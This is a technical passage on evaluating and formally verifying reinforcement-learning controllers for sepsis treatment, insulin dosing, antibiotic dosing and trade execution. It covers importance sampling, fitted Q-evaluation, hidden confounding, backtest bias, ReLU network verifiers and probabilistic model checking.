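Importance sampling uses only the outcomes that doctors' decisions produced. Model-based estimation instead learns from the records how each action changes a patient's state, then runs the new policy on simulated patients. *Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) trains a network, Q, to predict the return directly, without simulating patients. It uses the value update from the first section, but the next action is the new policy's choice, π(s′), instead of the action with the highest estimated value. The target for Q(s, a) is therefore r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

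Both methods can produce a precise estimate for a treatment that doctors almost never gave. They can also fail because doctors behave too uniformly. In preliminary experiments, *How Consistent are Clinicians?* found that adding doctors' actions to a model of sepsis did not significantly improve its predictions of how severe the disease would become. A model that doesn't capture the effect of treatment can't be used to determine which of two treatment policies is better.

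A *doubly robust* estimate uses importance sampling to correct a model's errors. For a single decision, the formula is:

V = (1/n) Σ [Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) + wᵢ(rᵢ − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

In the vasopressor example, suppose the model predicts 70% survival with the drug when the true figure is 80%. The 250 treated patients survive 10 percentage points more often than predicted, and each has a weight of 4. The correction is 4 × 250 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.1, which raises the estimate to the correct 80%. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero and the estimate is still correct.

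| Method | What it has to get right | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | How likely doctors were to choose each action | A few patients carry most of the weight |
| Model-based estimate or FQE | How actions affect later states or returns | Confident guesses about rare treatments |
| Doubly robust estimate | Either of the above | Both are wrong, or too few patients match |

The choice of estimation method can change the conclusion. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared policies that always or never give intravenous fluid to sepsis patients, using an organ-failure score in which lower is better. A standard doubly robust method found no clear difference, estimating 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping intervals. A method that allows for treatments missing from the records strongly favoured always giving fluid, with estimates of 62.1 for always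 and 68.6 for never and no overlap between the intervals.

### What the doctor saw and the database did not

All of these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A missing factor causes *hidden confounding*. Suppose 1,000 patients look identical in a database, but doctors at the bedside can see that 500 are much sicker. They give a vasopressor to 400 of the sicker patients and 100 of the others. Suppose also that the drug has no effect, and that 40% of the sicker patients and 10% of the others die.

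Of the 500 treated patients, 170 die (34%), compared with 80 of the 500 untreated patients (16%). All three methods would therefore estimate that never giving the drug reduces mortality from 25% to 16%, although it would prevent no deaths. Adding a million records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Hidden confounding is probably common in sepsis data. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) argues that doctors in the widely used MIMIC-III database probably acted on information it doesn't contain. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, calls the assumption of no hidden confounding "rarely true" and gives clinicians' unrecorded impressions as an example.

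### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician, whose unsafe recommendations are counted in the previous section, made off-policy evaluation of sepsis treatment widely known in 2018. Wighton announced the result for Imperial College London in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The researchers had used records of 96,000 patients from 130 US intensive care units. Wighton reported that the system's decision matched or beat the doctor's 98% of the time, and that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

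Neither result shows that the system would save lives. Where the system and the doctor disagreed, the records contain only the outcome of the doctor's decision, so the 98% figure depends on estimates of what would have happened if the doctor had followed the system. The link between matching doses and survival could come from confounding. If doctors and the system both recommend low doses for recovering patients, patients whose doses match will survive more often even if the system's other recommendations are poor.

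In 2019 Gottesman and colleagues listed seven pitfalls in evaluating such policies, including unsuitable estimators and too little analysis of confounding. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) checked three highly cited papers, including the AI Clinician paper, which relied on weighted importance sampling. None of the three reported fitted Q evaluation (FQE), an effective sample size or a test for confounding in the reward.

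Rhee also showed that a doubtful result can look convincing. He trained policies to choose drugs that prevent blood clots, using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months. When he added a penalty for early deterioration, he estimated using FQE that the policy beat doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard sensitivity analysis suggested that only an extremely strong hidden confounder could explain the result.

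Rhee then suspected that the reward mostly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. He trained a second model to predict disability from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. He adjusted the deterioration penalty in the same way. The estimated advantage fell to 0.0025, which was not statistically significant.

In principle, subtracting the predicted disability should not change the difference between two policies, because both are evaluated on the same patients and the same amount is subtracted from each. The fall therefore suggests that part of the advantage estimated by FQE came from the patients' initial condition rather than from treatment. The new reward also dropped a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, which could account for part of the fall. When the outcome was disability after one year, the old and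 new rewards differed mainly in the subtraction, and the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

Importance sampling could not resolve the question because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the data, or about 94 patients. Using the value estimates from the trained policy's own network would have been even worse. Over about 450 training runs, those estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as the ones from fitted Q evaluation (FQE).

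### A better score for a worse response

Some patient records come from cases where the family and doctors agreed to stop life support, so vasopressor doses fall while the patient's condition worsens. If the database doesn't record that treatment was no longer meant to keep the patient alive, a network may learn to give very ill patients less treatment. Ren and Liao (2026) call this "toxic mimicry" in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*.

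The researchers compared a network trained to copy doctors' doses with one that can't see earlier doses and gives less weight to common actions when it learns their value. The copying network had the higher FQE score, 65.3 against 63.4. They then raised the recorded lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, through 15 levels while holding everything else fixed. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment as lactate rises. The copying network's combined dose of fluid and vasopressor fell by about 15% before partly recovering, whereas the other network's rose steadily by about 10%.

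The test exposes a dangerous response that FQE missed, but it doesn't prove the cause. The data don't record which patients had moved to comfort care, so Ren and Liao can't check whether the network learned the response from them. Changing lactate alone also creates combinations of measurements that real patients may never have.

### When averaging reverses cause and effect

Sepsis researchers usually divide records into four-hour blocks and average the measurements in each. Suppose a nurse measures a glucose of 250 mg/dL at 9:00 and raises the insulin rate at 9:10. If the software pairs each block's action with measurements from the previous block, the high reading appears to follow the insulin instead of prompting it. In the MIMIC-IV database, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of cases where an insulin change followed a glucose reading within the same block.

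One experiment measured the effect of averaging records into four-hour blocks by training policies on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, then running the policies on the simulator. Policies trained on the four-hour blocks performed worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) on the averaged data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. On data with the original timings, its predictions were reasonably accurate.

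The simulated decisions came at random times, but nurses measure more often when a patient is unstable, so the size of the error may differ in hospitals. Shorter blocks may help. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) found that policies using one- or two-hour steps performed best and most stably overall, although the pattern varied with the training method.

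### Moving a policy to other hospitals

A policy can also look good in the hospital that supplied its data and much less so elsewhere. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) developed GLUCOSE, which recommends hourly insulin doses on the first day after heart surgery (*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*). They trained it on 5,228 patients from one Boston hospital, then tested it on 920 others from the same hospital and on 649 patients from a database covering many US hospitals.

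| | GLUCOSE, estimated return | Doctors' return | Estimated advantage | Doses identical to doctors' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital | 0.00 | −1.29 | 1.29 | 27.3% |
| Other hospitals | −0.63 | −1.02 | 0.39 | 20.3% |

The team used FQE. Importance sampling would be nearly useless with so few identical doses over as many as 24 hourly decisions. The estimated advantage fell by 70% at the other hospitals. This result may not represent those hospitals well, because the team excluded 4,838 patients whose drug records were incomplete. GLUCOSE recommended similar doses for the excluded patients, but the team couldn't estimate what those doses would have achieved.

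Desman and colleagues also found that time in range was highest when doctors gave the dose that GLUCOSE recommended. As with the AI Clinician, this could mean only that doctors and the policy agree about patients whose glucose is easy to control. A comparison with two endocrinologists gives stronger evidence, though of agreement with experts rather than of better outcomes. The endocrinologists chose doses for 20 patients after seeing each full record, and GLUCOSE's doses were closer to theirs than the treating doctors' were. The average difference was 0.9 units for GLUCOSE and 1.97 for the treating doctors in the original hospital, and 1.90 and 2.24 elsewhere.

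A test database can come from the same hospital as the training database. Ren and Liao trained their networks on MIMIC-III and tested them on MIMIC-IV, both of which come from one Boston hospital.

### Backtests and lucky strategies

Trading firms estimate a strategy's performance with a *backtest*, which replays past prices and calculates what the strategy would have earned. A simple replay leaves out the agent's own effect on prices. A common rule of thumb is that an order moves the price by the daily volatility multiplied by the square root of the order's fraction of daily volume. If the $50 share from the earlier examples moves by 3% on a typical day and 100 million shares change hands, an order for 100,000 shares moves the price by about five cents. The average share in the order then costs about three cents more, so the backtest would miss about $3,000 in costs, as much as the entire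 loss in the first section's example.

Picking the best of many strategies creates a different error. Suppose a firm tests 100 agents on 400 past orders and none of them has any real skill. If the price typically moves by one cent in a second, the average price over a 30-minute order typically differs from the starting price by about 24 cents, or $24,000 on 100,000 shares. Averaging over 400 orders reduces this noise to $24,000 / √400 = $1,200 an order. The best of 100 independent results averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning agent will appear to save about $3,000 an order, even though its expected saving on new orders is zero.

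A reviewer therefore needs to know how many agents the firm tried. If it tried one, luck alone has a 5% probability of producing a saving of at least about $2,000 an order. If it tried 100 independent agents, the best would have to save about $3,900 an order for the same probability. Real agents trade the same orders and often behave alike, so selecting the best introduces less bias than it would with independent agents, but the reviewer cannot correct for that bias if the firm reports only the winner.

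Medical researchers also select the best-scoring of many models. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and chose GLUCOSE by its score on the internal test patients. The published confidence interval implies a sampling error of about 0.033, so the best of 200 equally good models would exceed their average by at most about 0.09. Luck in the choice of test patients therefore explains little of the fall from 1.29 to 0.39. Differences between hospitals and errors in FQE are likelier causes.

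### What a market simulator adds

A simulator can include the reactions that a replay leaves out. ABIDES, an open-source simulator that David Byrd and colleagues developed at Georgia Tech, models an exchange and many traders who send it orders. An agent's order joins the simulated order book, uses up shares on offer, and changes what other traders see. ABIDES also simulates message delays, so researchers can test whether an agent depends on being faster than it would be in reality.

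The other traders in a simulated market follow rules that a researcher chose. They may produce realistic prices on an ordinary day and still react unrealistically to a large order, because many different sets of rules can produce similar prices. They also may not learn from their losses. The high-frequency traders in Byrd's spoofing experiment lost heavily to the guided agents, and a real firm would have changed its strategy or stopped trading. A firm can test a simulator by running its own past orders through it and comparing the simulated costs with the actual costs, especially for its largest orders.

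### What a reviewer should demand

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for medical studies, drawn from his stroke data and not yet validated elsewhere. Together with the failures above, it suggests the following checks for medicine and trading:

- **Enough relevant data.** The developers should report the effective sample size, both overall and for patients whose treatment would change. Rhee sets a minimum of 10% of the records, but the number of deaths or other outcomes behind the estimate matters more.
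- **Known results reproduced.** When Lee and colleagues applied their method to doctors' own decisions, it returned the observed mortality of 6.2%. A market simulator should likewise reproduce the cost of past orders.
- **More than one method.** Importance sampling and FQE should lead to the same conclusion. The developers should also score simple policies, such as never treating anyone, because a high score for an obviously bad policy reveals a faulty estimate.
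- **Tests for confounding.** The advantage should survive when the developers subtract each patient's predicted outcome from the reward, and they should state how strong a hidden influence would have to be to remove it.
- **Original timings.** The developers should show that averaging hasn't placed causes after their effects or hidden dangerous readings.
- **A full count of attempts.** The developers should list every model or strategy they tried, then test the chosen one once on data that played no part in the choice. For medicine these should come from a different hospital, and for trading from a later period.
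- **Sensible responses.** Worsening shock should not lead to less treatment without a clinical reason, and a larger order should not look cheaper per share merely because the backtest ignores its effect on prices.

The reviewer can reject an importance-sampling estimate if its effective sample size is too small. An FQE estimate may still look precise in that case, even though it rests mostly on the network's predictions about treatments that the records seldom contain.

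## Proving limits on a single decision

Tests and past records show how a policy behaves only in the situations they contain, but a requirement such as "never give more than this dose" applies in every situation. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds in every case a given model covers. In the simplest case, the model is the trained network without the patient or market, and the property is a limit on one decision.

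### Input regions and output conditions

An engineer begins by choosing an input region and an output condition. For the insulin controller, the region could be every combination of glucose from 70 to 250 mg/dL, a trend from −3 to 3 mg/dL a minute, and active insulin from 0 to 5 units. The condition could be that the next dose is at most 0.5 units. A proof would cover every combination in that region, but not a glucose reading of 251 mg/dL. If the network instead scores a list of actions and recommends the highest-scoring one, the condition could be that a forbidden action never scores highest.

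A verifier is a program that tries to settle such a question. It is *sound* if it never reports a proof of a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time and memory, it always finds either a proof or an input that violates the property. A million random tests can't prove a property, because violating inputs may lie between the tested ones.

Wider input regions are usually harder to verify. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons, which makes it comparable in size to a small dosing controller. In one test, they proved that changing each scaled input by up to 0.01 could not change the network's advice in a single situation. That proof took six seconds, while the proof for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours.

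### Bounding every output

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its dose is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the dose a controller chooses rises with its input x until it reaches 0.5, then stays there. An engineer wants to prove that the dose never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates a range for each neuron and combines them. The first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the limit. y could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first neuron and at most 0.5 in the second, which is impossible because both neurons receive the same x.

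The verifier can tighten the range by splitting the input region into pieces:

| Values of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | Bounds on y | Limit of 0.6 proved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | No |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Yes |

One piece is enough for the lower half. In the upper half, a piece from a to a + w has an upper bound of (a + w) − (a − 0.5) = 0.5 + w, so w can be at most 0.1. The upper half therefore needs five pieces, and the whole proof needs six.

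A better method keeps track of the shared input. For any slope s from 0 to 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) is at least s(x − 0.5), so the dose is at most x − s(x − 0.5). This bound is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5s. Setting s = 0 gives the interval bound of 1, while s = 1 gives the true maximum of 0.5 without any splitting.

Splitting takes far more computation as the number of inputs grows. If every input needed six pieces, two inputs would need 36 combinations, five would need 7,776, and 20 would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. At a million combinations a second, the last case would take 116 years. Verifiers avoid much of this work by splitting only where the bounds are too loose, but a trading agent with hundreds of inputs can still take too long to verify unless the region is narrow or the bounds are tight.

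Loose bounds can also be inconclusive. If the limit were 0.4, the range from −0.5 to 1 would neither prove that every dose stays within the limit nor show that any input breaks it. Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this approach as a range that lies entirely inside the unsafe set. That definition misses partial violations such as this one, where doses break the limit only when x is above 0.4.

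### Searching for a violation

The other approach is to look for an input that breaks the limit. A ReLU neuron is either active and passes its value on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes the status of every neuron, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard algorithms can quickly determine whether any input in the region breaks the limit.

In the worked example, the first neuron outputs x, so there are only two cases. If the second neuron is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and y = x. If it is active, y = 0.5. In both cases y stays below 0.6, which proves the limit. With a limit of 0.4, the search would return a violating input such as x = 0.45.

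Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, delays these case splits. It first allows some neurons to have inconsistent values, corrects them as it searches, and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To prove one property on 41 networks, Reluplex needed an average of about 37,000 splits per network.

An input that violates a property gives engineers a specific case to investigate. One violation confirmed a discrepancy that the ACAS Xu developers had also seen in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the developers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The requirement was wrong in that case, and retraining the networks to satisfy it could have made them worse.

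### What the hardness result means for small networks

Katz and colleagues also proved that finding a violation is *NP-complete*. They showed how to convert any 3-SAT problem, a hard type of logic puzzle, into a question about a ReLU network. A method that could answer every such question quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) filled a gap in the proof and showed that the problem remains hard with one layer and one output.

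Running the network once is enough to check a claimed violation, but proving that none exists may require a very long argument. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) therefore describes proving a property as *coNP-hard*, the counterpart of NP-hardness for proving that something does not exist.

These results concern the worst case as networks grow, so they don't imply that a particular controller is hard to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the case where the number of inputs is fixed. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions where its output is a linear function. With d inputs, h hidden layers and at most n neurons in each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(hd). If d and h are fixed, a verifier can check every region in time polynomial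 in n.

A polynomial running time can still be impractically long. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Froese and colleagues also showed that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, no method can do much better in the worst case. Verification is still practical for many small controllers because a verifier seldom has to examine more than a tiny fraction of a real network's regions. An engineer has to run a verifier to find out whether verification is practical for a given controller.

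### Tools and times in 2026

Marzari and colleagues list α,β-CROWN and Marabou among the tools that can check a trained policy directly. α,β-CROWN calculates bounds with adjustable slopes, like s in the example, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. It is complete only when it splits exhaustively or uses an exact solver. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, searches for violations and is sound and complete. Marzari and colleagues found that bound-based tools consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew.

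Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, tested 13 tools, not including Marabou. α,β-CROWN came first. Its results show how far verification has advanced and where it still struggles:

| Test | Inputs | Parameters | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
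| Aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| CIFAR-100 image recognition | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 image recognition | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, usually in less than five seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network on the first property and ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. Better hardware explains part of the speedup, since the newer tools could use graphics processors. In the image results, the number of parameters was a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 questions involved changing only one pixel, which leaves far fewer possibilities to check.

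Current tools should therefore be able to verify a small dosing network, but they make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN made one such error, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94. Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, came second and made none.

Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations, so a result very close to a limit may be unreliable. Engineers should check important properties with two independent tools and leave a margin below the real limit. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require proofs that separate software can check.

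### Accepting a small chance of error

Probabilistic verifiers save time by giving weaker guarantees. PT-LiRPA, for example, bounds the probability that a policy chooses an unsafe action somewhere in a region of uncertain inputs. Other tools estimate where in the input region the unsafe decisions lie. Marzari and colleagues compare several of these on VCAS, another aircraft task. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region, while ε-ProVe mapped 90.5% of it in 0.65 seconds, with an error of 0.02%.

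This speed helps in choosing which situations to add to training, but the missing 9.5% could contain the state that harms a patient. A low probability can also mislead, because even if unsafe inputs make up only one millionth of a region and random sampling rarely finds them, a controller could steer a patient into that part of the region every night.

### Properties worth proving

A property is worth proving if a violation would be dangerous and the engineer can state it precisely. These examples use the earlier insulin, sepsis and trading controllers:

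| Controller | Property | Can a simple clamp enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Dose never above (glucose − 70) / 50 minus active insulin, or zero if that is negative | Yes |
| Insulin | Never more insulin when glucose is lower and all other inputs are equal | No, because it compares two decisions |
| Sepsis | Never the highest vasopressor dose when mean arterial pressure is above 95 mm Hg | Yes, if clinicians agree on a replacement |
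| Trading | Shares bought, outstanding and newly ordered never above the customer's order | Yes |
| Trading | Never a smaller order when more shares remain and all other inputs are equal | No, because it compares two decisions |

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of a limit that depends on the patient's state. A network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations, based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network was trained on synthetic examples of clinicians' decisions, without reinforcement learning, but the same check applies to any policy network.

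The condition is c + K × dose ≤ the safe limit, where c is the present concentration and K is the rise in peak concentration per unit of drug. For example, if the limit is 20 mg/L, the present concentration is 14 mg/L, and each milligram raises the peak by 0.02 mg/L, the dose must be at most 300 mg. K depends on how quickly the patient absorbs and clears the drug, so the team supplies those values separately and uses Marabou to check the network.

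The choice of input region also matters. Sirman and colleagues describe the condition with temperature and white cell count fixed at their starting values, on the grounds that neither affects the drug's concentration. But both affect the dose the network chooses, so the check should cover every value they could take during treatment. Otherwise, the proof may no longer apply once the fever falls.

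Properties that compare two decisions are harder to prove because the verifier must analyse two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of neurons. For example, it looks for two sets of inputs that differ only in glucose, where the lower reading leads to the larger dose. In the 2026 competition, four tools found violations in all 50 questions about such ordering properties in ACAS Xu networks. The organisers had no description of how the proposers chose these properties, so some may not matter for safety. Still, the result suggests that ordinary training may not produce an ordering that seems obvious to an engineer.

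For a simple upper limit, adding a clamp often takes less work than proving something about the network. A clamp replaces y with the smaller of y and the limit L, which equals L − ReLU(L − y). Since ReLU is never negative, the result can't exceed L, whatever the network does. This guarantee still holds after retraining, whereas a proof about the network applies only to the weights the verifier checked.

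Engineers can also verify a clamp with established methods for ordinary software. *GlucOS* (2024) translates the code of an automated insulin system into Dafny, a programming language that supports proofs, and concentrates on the parts where verification would help most. The proof treats the person's actual glucose and the sensor reading as separate quantities. This matters because a clamp that relies on a false reading of 200 can allow a dangerous dose when the true value is 80.

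A clamp can still hide a poor policy. If the insulin network constantly outputs ten times the permitted dose, the patient always gets the maximum, whether or not it is appropriate. A proof that the network stays within the limit without the clamp, or an input that makes it exceed the limit, reveals more about the policy.

### Safe steps that add up to harm

A policy can satisfy a limit at every step and still cause harm, because the limit doesn't account for how the effects of those steps add up. Suppose a verifier proves that an insulin controller never gives more than 0.2 units beyond the background dose in five minutes. At the earlier figure of 50 mg/dL per unit, each dose lowers glucose by only 10 mg/dL. But if the controller gives the maximum 24 times in two hours, while the first dose is still acting, the doses will eventually lower glucose by 240 mg/dL. A person who started at 250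 mg/dL would be heading for a fatal low.

The limit on active insulin in the table above would catch this error, as long as the controller's estimate of active insulin is correct. But limits like this would not catch every harmful sequence of decisions. A trading agent could buy 1,000 shares in one second and sell them in the next without exceeding a 10,000-share position limit. If each round trip costs two cents a share, 900 of them in half an hour would lose $18,000.

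Checking more inputs or using a faster verifier doesn't solve this problem, because the network alone contains no information about how insulin accumulates or how trading costs add up. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Sirman, Daggitt and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a check of a dosing network with a separate proof about how the drug behaves in the body.

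## Proving properties of the whole treatment or trading process

To prove that a sequence of decisions is safe, an engineer has to combine the controller with a model of how each action changes the patient or market. *Reachability analysis* starts from a set of possible states and calculates every state this combined system could reach. *Probabilistic model checking* uses a finite list of states with known transition probabilities and calculates the exact probability of an event. Both produce results about the model, so their usefulness depends on how accurately it represents the real patient or market.

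### Following a set of states forward

Suppose a patient's glucose starts between 90 and 130 mg/dL, and at each step the controller halves the difference between glucose and a target of 110. If glucose is below 110, the controller cuts insulin and glucose rises. The new value is G − 0.5(G − 110), so the width of the true range halves at every step.

A verifier that calculates the range of glucose and the range of the insulin's effect separately gets a very different answer. For glucose between 90 and 130, the effect lies between a rise of 10 and a fall of 10. Combining the extremes gives a new range of 80 to 140, and the error grows from there:

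| Step | True range (mg/dL) | Range from separate bounds (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 to 130 | 90 to 130 |
| 1 | 100 to 120 | 80 to 140 |
| 2 | 105 to 115 | 65 to 155 |
| 3 | 107.5 to 112.5 | 42.5 to 177.5 |

After three steps, the calculated range includes a dangerous low that the patient can't reach. A better verifier tracks how the dose depends on glucose, as the sloped bounds in the previous section do. But a network's response isn't a straight line, so each step still adds some error, and the next step starts from a set that is already too large. Marzari and colleagues note that verifiers can limit this growth by splitting the set into smaller pieces, which takes more computation.

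Splitting the state space takes a lot of computation for realistic models. The glucose simulator that the FDA accepted in 2008 has 13 state variables, according to *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (2026). Dividing each variable into just ten intervals gives 10¹³ pieces before the first of the day's 288 decisions. In *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Bacci (2021) found that listing every state to three decimal places on a small control benchmark took more than five hours for runs longer than six steps. Six insulin decisions cover only half an hour, and the first dose peaks well after that.

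An engineer can avoid following every step by finding an *invariant*, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. In the example, every glucose value from 90 to 130 leads to a value from 100 to 120, so one step of calculation proves that glucose that starts in the 90 to 130 range stays there forever. Bacci used this idea to verify small learned controllers over unlimited time, including one for adaptive cruise control.

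### An antibiotic proof with no time limit

The vancomycin controller from the previous section is an example of using an invariant with a neural network. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the dose's own peak stays within the safe limit. Sirman and colleagues proved that if each dose meets this condition, the concentration stays within the limit after any number of doses, as long as the interval between doses is at least the time a dose takes to peak.

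When the controller gives a new dose, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined concentration can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, which the condition keeps small enough for the total concentration to stay within the limit until the next dose. The same argument then applies to that dose. In the earlier example, the controller could give up to 300 mg at a concentration of 14 mg/L. If the concentration has fallen to 11 mg/L by the next dose, the controller can give up to 450 mg.

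The team checked this argument in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof relies on Marabou's result about the network, which Rocq doesn't check, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the proof.

The larger weaknesses are in the model, which treats the body as a single compartment that absorbs vancomycin from the gut. The gut absorbs very little of this drug, and hospitals give it into a vein for severe infections. The model also assumes that the controller receives the exact concentration. The formula for total concentration adds up only the controller's doses, so any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is then left out of the calculation. As printed, the theorem fully covers only patients who start with no vancomycin in their blood, although the argument could probably be extended to the others.

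The proof also does not show whether the treatment works. The team did not evaluate the network's performance, and a network that gave almost no antibiotic would satisfy the upper limit.

### A glucose guarantee on two different models

*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an insulin controller keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The controller is a set of formulas, not a learned policy, but the paper shows how a proved controller behaves on a model other than the one used in its proof. The proof uses a standard model with three variables: glucose, insulin in the blood, and insulin's delayed effect. It allows each patient's parameters to vary within known limits and the effect of meals to take any value up to a maximum.

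The proof depends on how glucose changes at the edges of the safe range. At 180 mg/dL, insulin must lower glucose faster than the largest allowed meal raises it. At 70 mg/dL, the body must raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. With the paper's average parameters and a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL, the body raises glucose at the lower edge by 0.028 × (80 − 70) = 0.28 mg/dL a minute. The remaining insulin lowers it by 70X, where X is the strength of insulin's effect per minute, so X must be below 0.004 when glucose reaches 70. Because the pump can't remove insulin, the controller has to stop delivering it early enough for X to be below that limit by then.

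In 300 simulations with the three-variable model, glucose never left the range. The team then tested the controller on a 13-variable simulator with six virtual patients who ate three meals a day. On average, they spent 93.4% of the time in range and 6.6%, about 95 minutes a day, above 180. None went below 70. This is a good result by clinical standards, but under the theorem glucose should never exceed 180. At least one of the proof's assumptions must not have held in the simulator, either because its equations differ from the model's or because its patients or meals fell outside the assumed limits.

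### Calculating exact probabilities

Probabilistic model checking avoids growing ranges by working with a finite number of states. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, introduces it with a toy model of sepsis treatment that has two living states, 0 and 1, and two final states, survival and death:

| State | Action | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
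| 0 | a0 | State 1 (0.7) or survival (0.3) |
| 0 | a1 | State 1 (0.4) or death (0.6) |
| 1 | a0 | Survival (0.8) or death (0.2) |

The calculation runs backwards. A patient in state 1 survives with probability 0.8, so choosing a0 twice gives a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, while starting with a1 gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are the highest and lowest survival probabilities any policy can achieve in this model.

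For larger models, the checker finds the best achievable probability p(s) in every state by solving

p(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) p(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the worst case. To evaluate a trained policy, the checker uses the action the policy chooses in each state, which leaves a model with probabilities but no choices.

Engineers can also ask about the route a patient takes. In the toy model, a patient who receives a0 has a 0.3 probability of surviving without ever entering state 1. If state 1 stood for severe organ failure, this probability would be clinically useful information that is missing from the overall survival rate.

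### A sepsis policy with the best possible score

The tool COOL-MC connects a trained network to Storm, an established model checker. In February 2026 Gross applied it to ICU-Sepsis, a public benchmark built from the records of about 17,000 patients in the MIMIC-III database. The model has 717 states and the same 25 actions as the sepsis adviser in the first section. Each clinical state represents a cluster of similar patients, and the network takes the cluster's average values for 47 features as input.

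Gross first calculated the limits for all possible policies:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

"Severe" and "high" here mean the top quarter of values. A reviewer can use the limits as a scale for judging any policy on this benchmark. For example, a survival score of 0.80 is only about two-thirds of the way from the worst policy to the best, and a claimed score of 0.90 would have to be an error because it is above the upper limit.

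Gross then trained a deep network, and the checker calculated its survival probability as 0.8751, equal to the upper limit. This match was to be expected. The network first learned to copy the optimal policy that the model checker had already found. It then trained on 25,000 simulated patients, and the software replaced any suboptimal action it chose with an optimal one. The network also had about 800,000 weights, more than 1,000 for each state it had to memorise. The check confirms that the copying worked, but it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning discovered a good treatment.

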